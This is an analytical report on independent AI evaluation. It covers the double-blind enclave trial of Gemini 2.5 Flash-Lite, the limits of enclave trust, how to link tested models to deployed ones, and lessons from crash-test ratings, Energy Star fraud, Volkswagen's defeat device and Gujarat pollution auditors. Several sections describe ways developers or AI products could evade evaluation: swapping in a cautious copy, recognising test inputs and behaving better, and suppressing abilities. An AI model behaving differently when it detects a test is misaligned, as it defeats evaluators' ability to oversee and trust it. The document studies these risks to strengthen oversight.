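OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic rehearsed an earlier version of the trial in 2024, using public stand-ins for both secrets, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, replaced the institute's test. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud and used an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) designed for AI.

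Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable to the owner of a commercial model. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined acknowledges that the rehearsal missed the main goal, because neither organisation had put anything confidential in the enclave.

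Google announced the real trial on 27 August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model whose weights are secret. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Sean McGregor and Miles Brundage now work. It used prompts from the reserved part of AILuminate that no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted Gemini's answers and graded them.

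Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content harmful specifically in Singapore. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

The trial showed that a large company and outside evaluators could agree to put real secrets into the same enclave and complete a test. It provided no public evidence about Gemini's safety, because Trask and colleagues report no scores. They also don't report how many prompts the evaluators used or how long the work took. Fifteen of the paper's 30 authors have a Google affiliation, and most of the others work for the evaluators, MLCommons or OpenMined, so the published account comes from people with an interest in the method's success.

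They say the enclave slows computing by less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from a measurement in the trial. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put the slowdown at about 5–7% for ordinary use. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting, so neither figure comes from a disinterested party. Even if the true slowdown were several times greater, it would hardly matter for a test that an authority runs once per product.

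The human work is a bigger obstacle. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. McGregor and colleagues estimated that running an existing test on the next product could cost effectively nothing, but that estimate can't hold if lawyers and engineers on both sides have to approve each run. Trask and colleagues hope that standard software will eventually reduce this work to something like the padlock symbol in a web browser. An authority could also save work by having every vendor accept the same contract and approved test program.

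It is also uncertain how well the method will work for the largest models. Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU, but Trask and colleagues expect models with trillions of parameters to need many connected machines. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could then reveal something about the model's design.

### Google as both developer and host

An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not colluding against the user. This is usually a reasonable assumption, since a cloud company would risk far more than it could gain by exploiting a customer's data. In the trial, however, Google was both the cloud company and the developer that the prompts had to stay hidden from.

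Google would have needed less help to cheat than the general theory suggests. The evaluators relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation, so a dishonest Google could in principle have vouched for software the evaluators had not approved. The evaluators also couldn't fully check the operating system. Its source code is open and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact files because building them requires Google's private signing keys.

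The rule about permitted functions did not cover all the code either. Some of the code that ran Gemini used Google's own functions instead of those in public libraries, and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering work. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. For that code, AVERI had to rely on Google and on whatever limits the surrounding software placed on outgoing data. This was a substantial gap, because the rule is what makes it safe to run another party's secret code. Trask and colleagues disclose all these limitations and plan to work on them.

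NCC Group reviewed a different Google system, Private AI Compute, which processes phone users' data in enclaves and on Google's own AI chips. Google commissioned the review, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it, but it did not cover the underlying processor enclaves. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a rogue administrator should not be able to get at users' data, but that Google could expose the data if it decided to "as a whole organization". They considered this unavoidable, since whoever builds the hardware could always add a hidden way to get data out. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips in the double-blind trial, which should give better protection, but Google's control of the attestation removes much of that advantage.

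The trial's safeguards were therefore strong against accidents and curious employees, but weak against a deliberate decision by Google to see the prompts. They were still better than a promise not to log prompts, because test questions can easily get into training data by accident. There is no sign that Google tried to see the prompts, and doing so would have risked its reputation for one small model's score. An authority whose ratings decided large sales could not assume that developers had so little to gain by cheating.

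A separate host would help, and the 2024 rehearsal had one, since Microsoft's cloud belonged to neither Anthropic nor the UK institute. Large companies sometimes entrust confidential work to a competitor's machines. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple describes running its private AI service on Google's cloud, with NVIDIA and Intel enclaves and software that outside researchers can verify. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI on patient data in Google's enclaves without exposing the data or the model's code. The host need not own the model or the data. If Google put Gemini's weights on another company's cloud, it would have to make the same assumption about the host and the chip's manufacturer that it asks evaluators to make.

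Enclaves can also fail without any collusion. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in them, and manufacturers have issued fixes. A user can refuse to send data to a chip with outdated firmware, but this doesn't protect against a weakness nobody has reported yet. An authority can't take back a test set that has leaked, so it would be wise to upload only the items needed for each test.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves. Anyone who doubted one manufacturer could then rely on another's attestation. But the test and the model would be in more places, and a single broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

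### Whether the tested model is the product

An attestation shows which software ran in the enclave, but customers may be using something else. A developer knows that the copy it loads into the enclave is for a test, and could supply a more cautious version. Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, but, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, an AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights Google loaded matched those used in its public service.

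Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to link the model that was tested to the model that customers use. The enclave computes a hash of the model it tests and publishes it with the score in a public log. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into a second enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and runs the model only if the two match. Customers receive a signed statement with every answer, linking the answer to the tested model and its score.

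Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the later figure of 5–7% suggests that this was too pessimistic.

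Developers would have to serve every customer from an enclave, which is a harder problem. They would also need a new test, or at least a new log entry, whenever they changed the model. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two perform alike.

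An authority could make a cheaper check by exposing some of its secret test items. It could run 1,000 reserved prompts in the enclave and then send the same prompts through the public service, mixed with ordinary traffic. If about 2% of answers broke the rules, a difference of more than roughly 1.2 percentage points between the two runs would be unlikely to arise by chance. This would catch a crude substitution but not a slight one, and the authority would have to retire the prompts afterwards.

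A product also includes more than its weights. In Private AI Compute, a separate server filters the model's answers before they reach the user. Trask and colleagues don't say whether Gemini ran with such a filter, which could greatly change a safety score. Résumé software also includes the vendor's instructions to the model and rules for turning its answers into a ranking. If the vendor built its product on another company's language model, it has no weights to upload, so that company would have to take part in the test.

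### What the evaluator is allowed to see

In the general design, the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate figures, such as the share of answers that broke the rules. But in the trial, AVERI sensibly read and graded the answers itself. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues shows what an evaluator can miss when it sees only a total. On the general-knowledge test, their scoring program could not interpret about one answer in ten. Leaving those answers out raised the model's accuracy from 51.4% to 57.4%. An evaluator who saw only the first figure could not tell how much of the low score came from gaps in the model's knowledge and how much from answers in the wrong format.

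A total also hides faulty questions and grading errors, such as the correct answers that the MATH scoring program rejected. In a safety test, it counts a mildly offensive joke the same as usable instructions for a weapon, unless the evaluator's program separates them. Developers have some reason to prefer totals, because a dishonest evaluator could hide information about the weights in a long output. But ordinary customers can read the model's answers too, so the developer loses little by letting the evaluator see them.

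The developer also can't see which answers failed. Google could neither correct the faults that AVERI found nor challenge a grade it thought wrong, unless AVERI chose to share examples. An authority could disclose a few failed items to each developer and then retire them, but it would need a steady supply of new ones.

There is also an argument for letting developers see the test beforehand. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but answer that evaluators could get much of the same help from better access to the model and more information about it, without showing the developer their test.

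Some researchers want evaluators to look inside the model as well. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that tests of a model's answers alone can miss hidden risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* gives two examples, abilities that a model suppresses and dangerous knowledge that its developer has only partly removed. Both papers propose using enclaves to let evaluators study a model's internal workings without taking its weights. An evaluator might record activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, while other software limits how much data can leave the enclave.

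This kind of inspection takes more computing time than an ordinary test. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a trial with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters running on eight GPUs, in which the enclave made the work about a third slower. The chips themselves ran at nearly full speed, but the enclave had to encrypt everything that passed between the main processor and the GPUs. Normally the main processor can start a long recorded sequence of operations with a single instruction. The inspection tool prevented this, so the processor had to send each instruction separately. In a breakdown of the causes, sending instructions separately accounted for 33 percentage points of a 38% slowdown.

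A slowdown of that size is acceptable for an occasional audit, but the more an evaluator can record, the more it might learn about how to copy the model. Rating résumé software for fairness doesn't require that risk, because the authority needs only the software's decisions, the correct answers and each applicant's demographic group to calculate the error rates.

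## What crash-test ratings and energy labels have achieved

McGregor and Hostetler compare an evaluation authority's results to crash-test ratings for cars and energy-efficiency ratings for appliances. Both kinds of rating have a record going back decades by which to judge the comparison. Drivers of cars with high crash-test ratings are less likely to die in a crash, and manufacturers have redesigned many models to earn better ratings. Energy labels have a more mixed record, partly because the Energy Star programme relied mostly on manufacturers' own efficiency claims for its first 18 years. Some manufacturers have also designed products that do better on the test than in ordinary use, and AI developers could do the same much more cheaply.

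### How the testers choose and rate cars

The US government started its crash-test rating programme in 1978 and began awarding stars in 1993. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, the programme is voluntary, but nearly all major manufacturers take part. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs it, gets its test cars from dealers and concentrates on new or redesigned models that it expects to sell well. For the frontal rating, it runs the car into a solid wall at 35 miles an hour. Other tests hit the car from the side, slide it into a pole and assess how easily it rolls over. Sensors in the crash dummies record the forces on them. NHTSA converts these forces into a probability of serious injury and compares it with a baseline of 15%. A car earns five stars if the probability is below about 10%,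 and one star if it is 40% or more.

In September 2026 NHTSA published its first results on how well cars protect pedestrians. In these tests, dummy heads and legs strike the bonnet, windshield area and bumper. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from ten manufacturers met the new criteria. A car's page lists its result as pass, fail, pending or "not submitted". The last label matters because a manufacturer that expects a bad result has a reason to withhold it, like the chatbot providers that refused to let MLCommons publish their grades.

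The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also buys cars from dealers and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its original side test, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of a pickup truck or SUV hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Dummies the size of a small woman sit in the driver's seat and behind it. The rating combines the forces on the dummies, whether their heads hit anything hard, and how far the pillar between the doors is pushed in.

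Euro NCAP, backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has published car safety ratings since 1997. It buys cars anonymously from dealers, or picks them from the production line if they are not yet on sale. It scores several aspects of safety separately and requires a minimum score in each for five stars, so excellent protection for the driver can't make up for a front end that is dangerous to pedestrians.

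A tester that shops as an ordinary customer knows it has the product people actually buy, and it doesn't need the manufacturer's consent. AI evaluators often lack these advantages. A company can enter NIST's face recognition test with software it doesn't sell. An evaluation authority could subscribe to a résumé screener, but the contract might forbid benchmarking, and if the software ran on the vendor's servers, the vendor could record the test résumés.

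### Ratings and deaths on the road

A rating is useful to buyers only if it predicts what happens outside the laboratory. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund compared the side ratings with US crashes from 2000 to 2009. They took deaths from a government census of fatal crashes and estimated the total number of crashes from a national sample of police reports. They included only cars with standard side airbags, so that the airbags alone couldn't explain the results. The table uses ratings they recalculated for the driver alone.

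| Driver's side rating | Driver deaths in left-side crashes per million cars registered for a year | Driver deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes | Risk of death in such a crash compared with "poor", after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.35 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 6.81 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 12.32 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 17.11 | 347 | – |

The last column adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Well-rated cars could have fewer deaths per registered car just because careful people buy them and crash less often. But deaths per crash don't depend on how often people crash, and they show almost the same pattern, so most of the difference probably comes from the cars.

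The study is much less informative about small differences between ratings. The adjusted risk was 16% lower in good cars than in acceptable ones, but only 44 drivers died in acceptable cars. A rough calculation from the numbers of deaths suggests that the true risk in good cars could be anywhere from 40% lower to 18% higher. A buyer would be right to avoid a poor car but would have little reason to pay extra for a good one over an acceptable one.

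Teoh and Lund also found that, of the parts that make up the rating, how well the car's structure held up best predicted whether the driver survived. The rating for head and neck injuries didn't predict deaths in the expected direction, although almost anyone designing a side test would include it. An AI evaluator that combines several measurements into one score may have similar weak parts, and would need data on real harm to find them.

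The newer small overlap test has a smaller measured effect. In this test, only the outer quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, as it might hit a tree or a pole. The main front structure absorbs little of the impact, so the rest of the car has to protect the driver. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* notes that the 5% was not statistically significant.

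These figures cover all frontal crashes, because the government's data don't identify small overlap crashes. An earlier IIHS study found that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in an older test. If the whole benefit came from that quarter, a 12% reduction overall would mean a reduction of nearly half in small overlap crashes.

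IIHS was judging its own ratings in both studies, but European data show a similar pattern. The Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared Euro NCAP's early ratings with injuries in two-car collisions. They found that the risk of severe or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating. They found no such link for minor injuries.

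These studies show that ratings predict deaths, but not that ratings prevent them. Cars did improve after IIHS began testing. Only 17% of the cars it put through the side test in 2003 earned a good rating, but every car it tested in 2010 did. The test may not explain all of that improvement, because manufacturers had also jointly committed to fitting side airbags that protect the head, and federal rules on side protection were about to take effect. A better way to isolate the effect of a test is to look at parts of the same car that nobody tested.

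### The untested passenger side

IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012, on the driver's side only, because every car has a driver but many carry no passenger. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. To find out whether passengers had also benefited, IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger side, as *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports.

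| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door came open. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely. When engineers took off the bumper covers, they could see that these two cars had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides but were weaker on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their manufacturers probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal around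 the driver, which nobody could have seen by inspection.

Some of the smaller differences have innocent explanations. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also strengthen the driver's side, and two crashes of the same car never go exactly alike. IIHS thought the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V might be normal variation, but that can't explain a 13-inch difference.

A further check suggests that testing made the difference. IIHS also crashed the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4 in its older moderate overlap test, where 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, and both did well. Countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a manufacturer selling the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. At the time, only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and only on one side.

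The manufacturers hadn't cheated. IIHS had even encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that would let them improve more models sooner. The improvements made drivers safer and are some of the best evidence that ratings affect how companies build cars. They are also a clear example of companies improving only what a rating measures. Protection on the passenger side matters too, since more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

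IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required an acceptable or good result for its highest award for 2018. FenderBender (2018) reported that by April 2018, five of seven small SUVs in a new round had earned good ratings on that side. Nearly every car that IIHS tests now gets a good rating on both sides. IIHS might have avoided the problem from the start by choosing the side at random after buying the car. Manufacturers would then have had a reason to strengthen both sides because they wouldn't have known which one would be tested, although a manufacturer could still have gambled on the choice.

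When nearly every product gets the top grade, the grade no longer helps buyers choose. IIHS has responded by making its tests harder. Once all new cars were doing well in the original side test, it introduced a heavier and faster barrier. In the first round for small SUVs, one was rated good, nine acceptable, eight marginal and two poor, according to Automotive Fleet. The old test had still been useful, because the cars kept the strength it had required.

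### How energy labels work

US shoppers see two energy labels. One is EnergyGuide, the yellow label that federal rules have required on many household appliances since 1980. It shows the appliance's estimated yearly running cost and where that falls in the range for similar models. Manufacturers test their own products using methods the Department of Energy prescribes.

Energy Star is a voluntary label for products that meet a standard, usually 10 to 25% stricter than the legal minimum. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy joined in 1996. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers.

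Energy Star and EnergyGuide suit different buyers. A shopper in a hurry can look for the Energy Star mark, but it doesn't distinguish a refrigerator that just meets the standard from one that is far better. It also gives manufacturers little reason to exceed the standard. The economist Sébastien Houde found that refrigerator makers design many models to meet the requirement almost exactly. EnergyGuide has no such cut-off, but shoppers have to compare numbers. An authority choosing between a certificate and a score would face the same trade-off, and publishing both would shorten the useful life of its test data more than publishing one.

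### Fifteen invented products

In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. They then submitted 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 won approval, two were rejected and three had received no answer when the investigation ended.

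One approved product was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system checked only whether the energy figures were plausible. A room air cleaner also won approval, although the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor took 30 minutes to approve. Officials questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on their list, but accepted the fake company's emailed confirmation.

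Independent checks worked when officials made them. Only four of the 20 products required third-party verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after finding that the industry's testing institute had never tested it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification by a designated laboratory. The third product, an air cleaner, was supposed to have a safety file number from Underwriters Laboratories, but GAO left the space blank. When officials asked about it, the fake company replied that the product met the standard, and they accepted this without checking. GAO never received an answer about the fourth product, a string of decorative lights.

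GAO tested only how products got the label, not the checks on products already in shops, so its results don't show how many real products carried the label wrongly. Most manufacturers may well have reported honest figures. Energy Star reported saving Americans more than $19 billion on energy bills in 2008, but that figure is hard to assess because so many of the underlying efficiency claims were unchecked.

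### Third-party certification

The two agencies had already planned stricter checks in December 2009, so GAO's March 2010 report was not the only cause of the reform. In September 2010, *Energy Star to Require Third-Party Testing* (Schwartz, 2010) reported that the programme was ending self-certification. Under the rules in ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification*, a product can carry the label only after a recognised laboratory has tested it and a recognised certification body has reviewed the result. According to the accreditation body A2LA, the laboratory can still belong to the manufacturer if a certifier supervises it.

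Later checks are more independent. Every year, certifiers obtain some of the products they have certified and send them to a third-party laboratory. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* says that EPA may nominate up to half of these products and the certifiers choose the rest at random. If a product fails, the certifier has two business days to tell EPA, which can then withdraw the label.

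The system covers at least 10% of certified models, according to ENERGY STAR's description of the programme. If EPA used all its nominations, a model it did not suspect would have only about a 5% chance of a re-test each year, or 14% over three years. A dishonest manufacturer might accept those odds unless the penalty was heavy. The nominations help because EPA can choose products with suspiciously good figures, like GAO's dehumidifier.

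Re-testing AI products could be much cheaper than buying refrigerators to test, but only if the authority had enough fresh test data. It would also need access to the version that customers were using.

Both US schemes also depend on the government's priorities. In September 2025, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed the five-star rating updates planned for the 2026 model year. Energy Star is moving from EPA to the Department of Energy under a plan the agencies released in August 2026. According to ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026), the transfer is expected to take until July 2027.

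### Whether labels change what people buy

GAO's fake companies received real enquiries from buyers. One firm wanted to place large, repeated orders for an invented power adapter because it had found the manufacturer on Energy Star's website. This shows that some buyers used the list to find suppliers, but it doesn't show whether they would otherwise have bought less efficient products.

Studies of shoppers give mixed results. Houde found that refrigerator buyers fell into several groups. Some would pay more for the Energy Star mark than the energy savings it represented were worth, some paid attention to running costs, and others cared about neither. In an online experiment, the economists Lucas Davis and Gilbert Metcalf asked people to make hypothetical choices between air conditioners. Some saw the usual EnergyGuide label, which uses national averages, and others saw one based on electricity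 prices and typical use in their own state. The local labels did not make people choose more efficient models on average, but they did lead people to choose efficient models where these would save more money and cheaper models where efficiency would save less.

Hunt Allcott and Richard Sweeney ran an experiment on real purchases with a large retailer that sold water heaters by telephone. Telling callers about energy savings had no detectable effect on sales of efficient models, but combining large rebates with bonuses for the sales staff increased them. The staff gave the information mainly to callers who seemed interested, although they were supposed to give it to others too.

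Information therefore seems to help people who already want it, while many others respond to financial incentives. Energy Star offered both. When GAO investigated, federal agencies generally had to buy products that carried the label or met a similar standard, and states were about to spend nearly $300 million on rebates for Energy Star appliances. Some of the label's apparent influence on the market must have come from these rules and payments. A rating for résumé software might likewise matter most if public employers could buy only rated products. Crash ratings may also influence manufacturers more than buyers, since a carmaker may redesign a model to avoid bad publicity even if few customers look up the rating. The studies of road deaths did not examine this possibility.

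### Products that recognise a test

GAO's report mentions earlier findings that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. In 2010, the Australian consumer group Choice found that two LG refrigerator models could detect conditions like those in a testing laboratory and switch to an energy-saving mode. They used more electricity in a kitchen than their labels stated. LG agreed to compensate buyers.

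The clearest case is Volkswagen, whose software ran a car's emission controls properly when it detected an official emissions test and weakened them on the road. In the test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds without steering. The software detected this from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

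Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected official emissions tests and lowered emissions during them, so the cars passed for years. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in a Jetta and a Passat and drove them on ordinary roads. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. After the researchers reported their results in 2014, regulators pressed for an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. It pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. The European Union has since added a road test to its laboratory test for new models.

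Withholding test data would not have prevented this, because Volkswagen's software only had to detect that a test was under way. An AI product could also behave better whenever its inputs looked like test items, even if it had never encountered those items. An authority would therefore have to hide the fact that it was testing as well as the test data, for example by sending some test résumés through an ordinary customer's account. The road test that caught Volkswagen worked in much the same way, since the car's software could not distinguish it from ordinary driving.

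### How far the comparison with AI holds

Crash testers can publish everything about a test because, to do well against a known barrier, a manufacturer has to build a structure strong enough to withstand it. That structure will also help in a collision with a tree. A language model can memorise a known set of test questions without gaining any ability that helps it answer others. In this respect, McGregor and Hostetler are right that crash tests are much harder to cheat.

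Like AI systems, cars can be tailored to a published test. The RAV4 was well prepared for the published crash but not for its mirror image. Car ratings also increasingly depend on software. NHTSA's information for 2027 models covers automatic emergency braking and systems that keep a car in its lane. A manufacturer could in principle tune such a system to the standard test targets and road layouts without making it much better at recognising real pedestrians. Testers may eventually need to withhold some scenarios for this part of the rating.

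Cars change slowly enough that one crash test can stand for several model years, and Teoh and Lund could group those years together because the structure stayed the same. A résumé vendor can change its product overnight. McGregor and Hostetler propose running the tests automatically after every modification and recording which version was trained on which data. That works well inside a company, but an outside authority that released a score every time would soon wear out its test data, whereas a crash tester can reuse the same barrier. If a vendor updated its product weekly and received an exact score each time, the majority-vote attack could add about 2.3 points to its score in a year on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no items, and about 5 points in five years. Reporting only whether each version passed would greatly reduce this problem, as would re-testing only after major changes.

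A car also has one main use, and a few kinds of crash account for most of the deaths. Even so, IIHS did not start testing one kind until 2012, though it made up about a quarter of the serious frontal crashes in cars with good ratings. A general-purpose language model may write advertisements, answer medical questions and screen job applicants, and nobody has a complete list of its uses. No small set of tests could represent all of them, so a five-star rating for the model as a whole would mean very little.

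The comparison with AI evaluation is weakest on the measurement of harm. Almost everyone agrees that a death in a crash is bad, and the US government counts every one. Researchers can use these counts to find out which ratings predict survival and which parts of them don't, and testers can use them to drop tests that don't work. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* reports that NHTSA proposed in 2026 to drop a test of side airbags because its results did not correlate with real injuries and were hard to reproduce. Energy labels also have an agreed unit, although households use their appliances differently.

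Nobody keeps a comparable count of the people harmed by AI products. When software wrongly rejects a suitable applicant, usually neither the applicant nor the employer finds out. People also disagree about what counts as fair. An authority could measure error rates by demographic group precisely and still not know whether a better score led to fairer hiring.

Even with an agreed measure, checking a rating takes time. Teoh and Lund needed ten years of crash data, including 357 driver deaths, from cars that had spent a total of about 53 million years on the road. By the time an authority had collected that much evidence about one version of a language model, the developer would have released many newer ones. The authority could still learn whether its testing method predicted harm across successive versions, but only if it kept the method reasonably stable.

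### Narrow products come closer

A defender of the comparison can reply that nobody needs to rate a general-purpose model. McGregor and Hostetler propose standards for product categories, and advise developers to start with a small scope and expand it only as they collect evidence. Software that compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph does one job and its errors are easy to define. NIST has ranked such software for years. A résumé screener for nursing jobs in one country also resembles a car much more than a chatbot does.

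*Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards* (Colford, 2018) proposed that regulators extend five-star crash-test ratings to the software of self-driving cars, starting with simulations of the 100 most common situations, such as merging into freeway traffic. Developers would help to choose the situations but would not have to share their own training scenarios. Colford worked for a company that sold simulation software, so he had a commercial interest in the idea. Starting with 100 situations would still make the task manageable, but the authority would have to vary the details of each one and keep them secret so that developers could not fit their software to 100 known examples.

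Narrowing the product removes much of the difficulty of testing for countless uses and makes agreement on a measure of harm more likely, but it does not slow updates. A narrow product may even change without any action by its vendor, if it relies on another company's language model and that company replaces the model. The vendor would have to pay for a fixed version of the model or tell the authority about every change.

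A narrow category can also have a bad test. McGregor and Hostetler describe the industry's standard test for software that detects the word "Alexa". The test is about as close to a crash test as AI evaluation gets, with one simple task and a calibrated dummy head and torso in a laboratory. But most of the speakers in the test data had a standard Nebraska accent, and the recordings of other speech came largely from radio programmes with trained broadcasters. Products built to this standard worked less well for Black people and sometimes activated when nobody had said the word. In one incident, a device switched itself on, recorded a voice message and sent it.

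Like the passenger's side of the RAV4, these speakers were not covered by the standard test, so a better score would not have revealed the problem. Outside researchers found many of the biases in such software, whereas IIHS found the weakness in its own ratings by crashing seven cars that had already passed. An evaluation authority would need money to run similar experiments on products it had already certified, using accents, jobs or applicants that its regular test left out.

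## Who pays the evaluator: a field experiment, precedents and plans

Auditors report more honestly when the firm they audit neither chooses nor pays them, as long as someone also re-checks their work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found this in a two-year experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Several plans from 2025 and 2026 would apply parts of this arrangement to AI, where the developer usually chooses the evaluator and often pays it.

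### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the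 study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
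- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

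Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors had not known their readings might be checked. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where a factory looks compliant without attracting attention.

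| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | In auditors' reports | In re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Some auditors still invented readings under the new system, but the share of false reports fell to about 5%, a reduction of roughly 80%.

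The same audit firms were more honest when someone else paid and checked them, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement under the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports with its own reports under the other system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system, and the dirtiest ones had improved most. Factories had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of them in the year before the study. An honest AI rating would have a similar effect only if buyers or regulators acted on it.

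The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the re-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They added accuracy pay a year later. Some evidence suggests that it brought a further improvement, but they did not randomise it separately.

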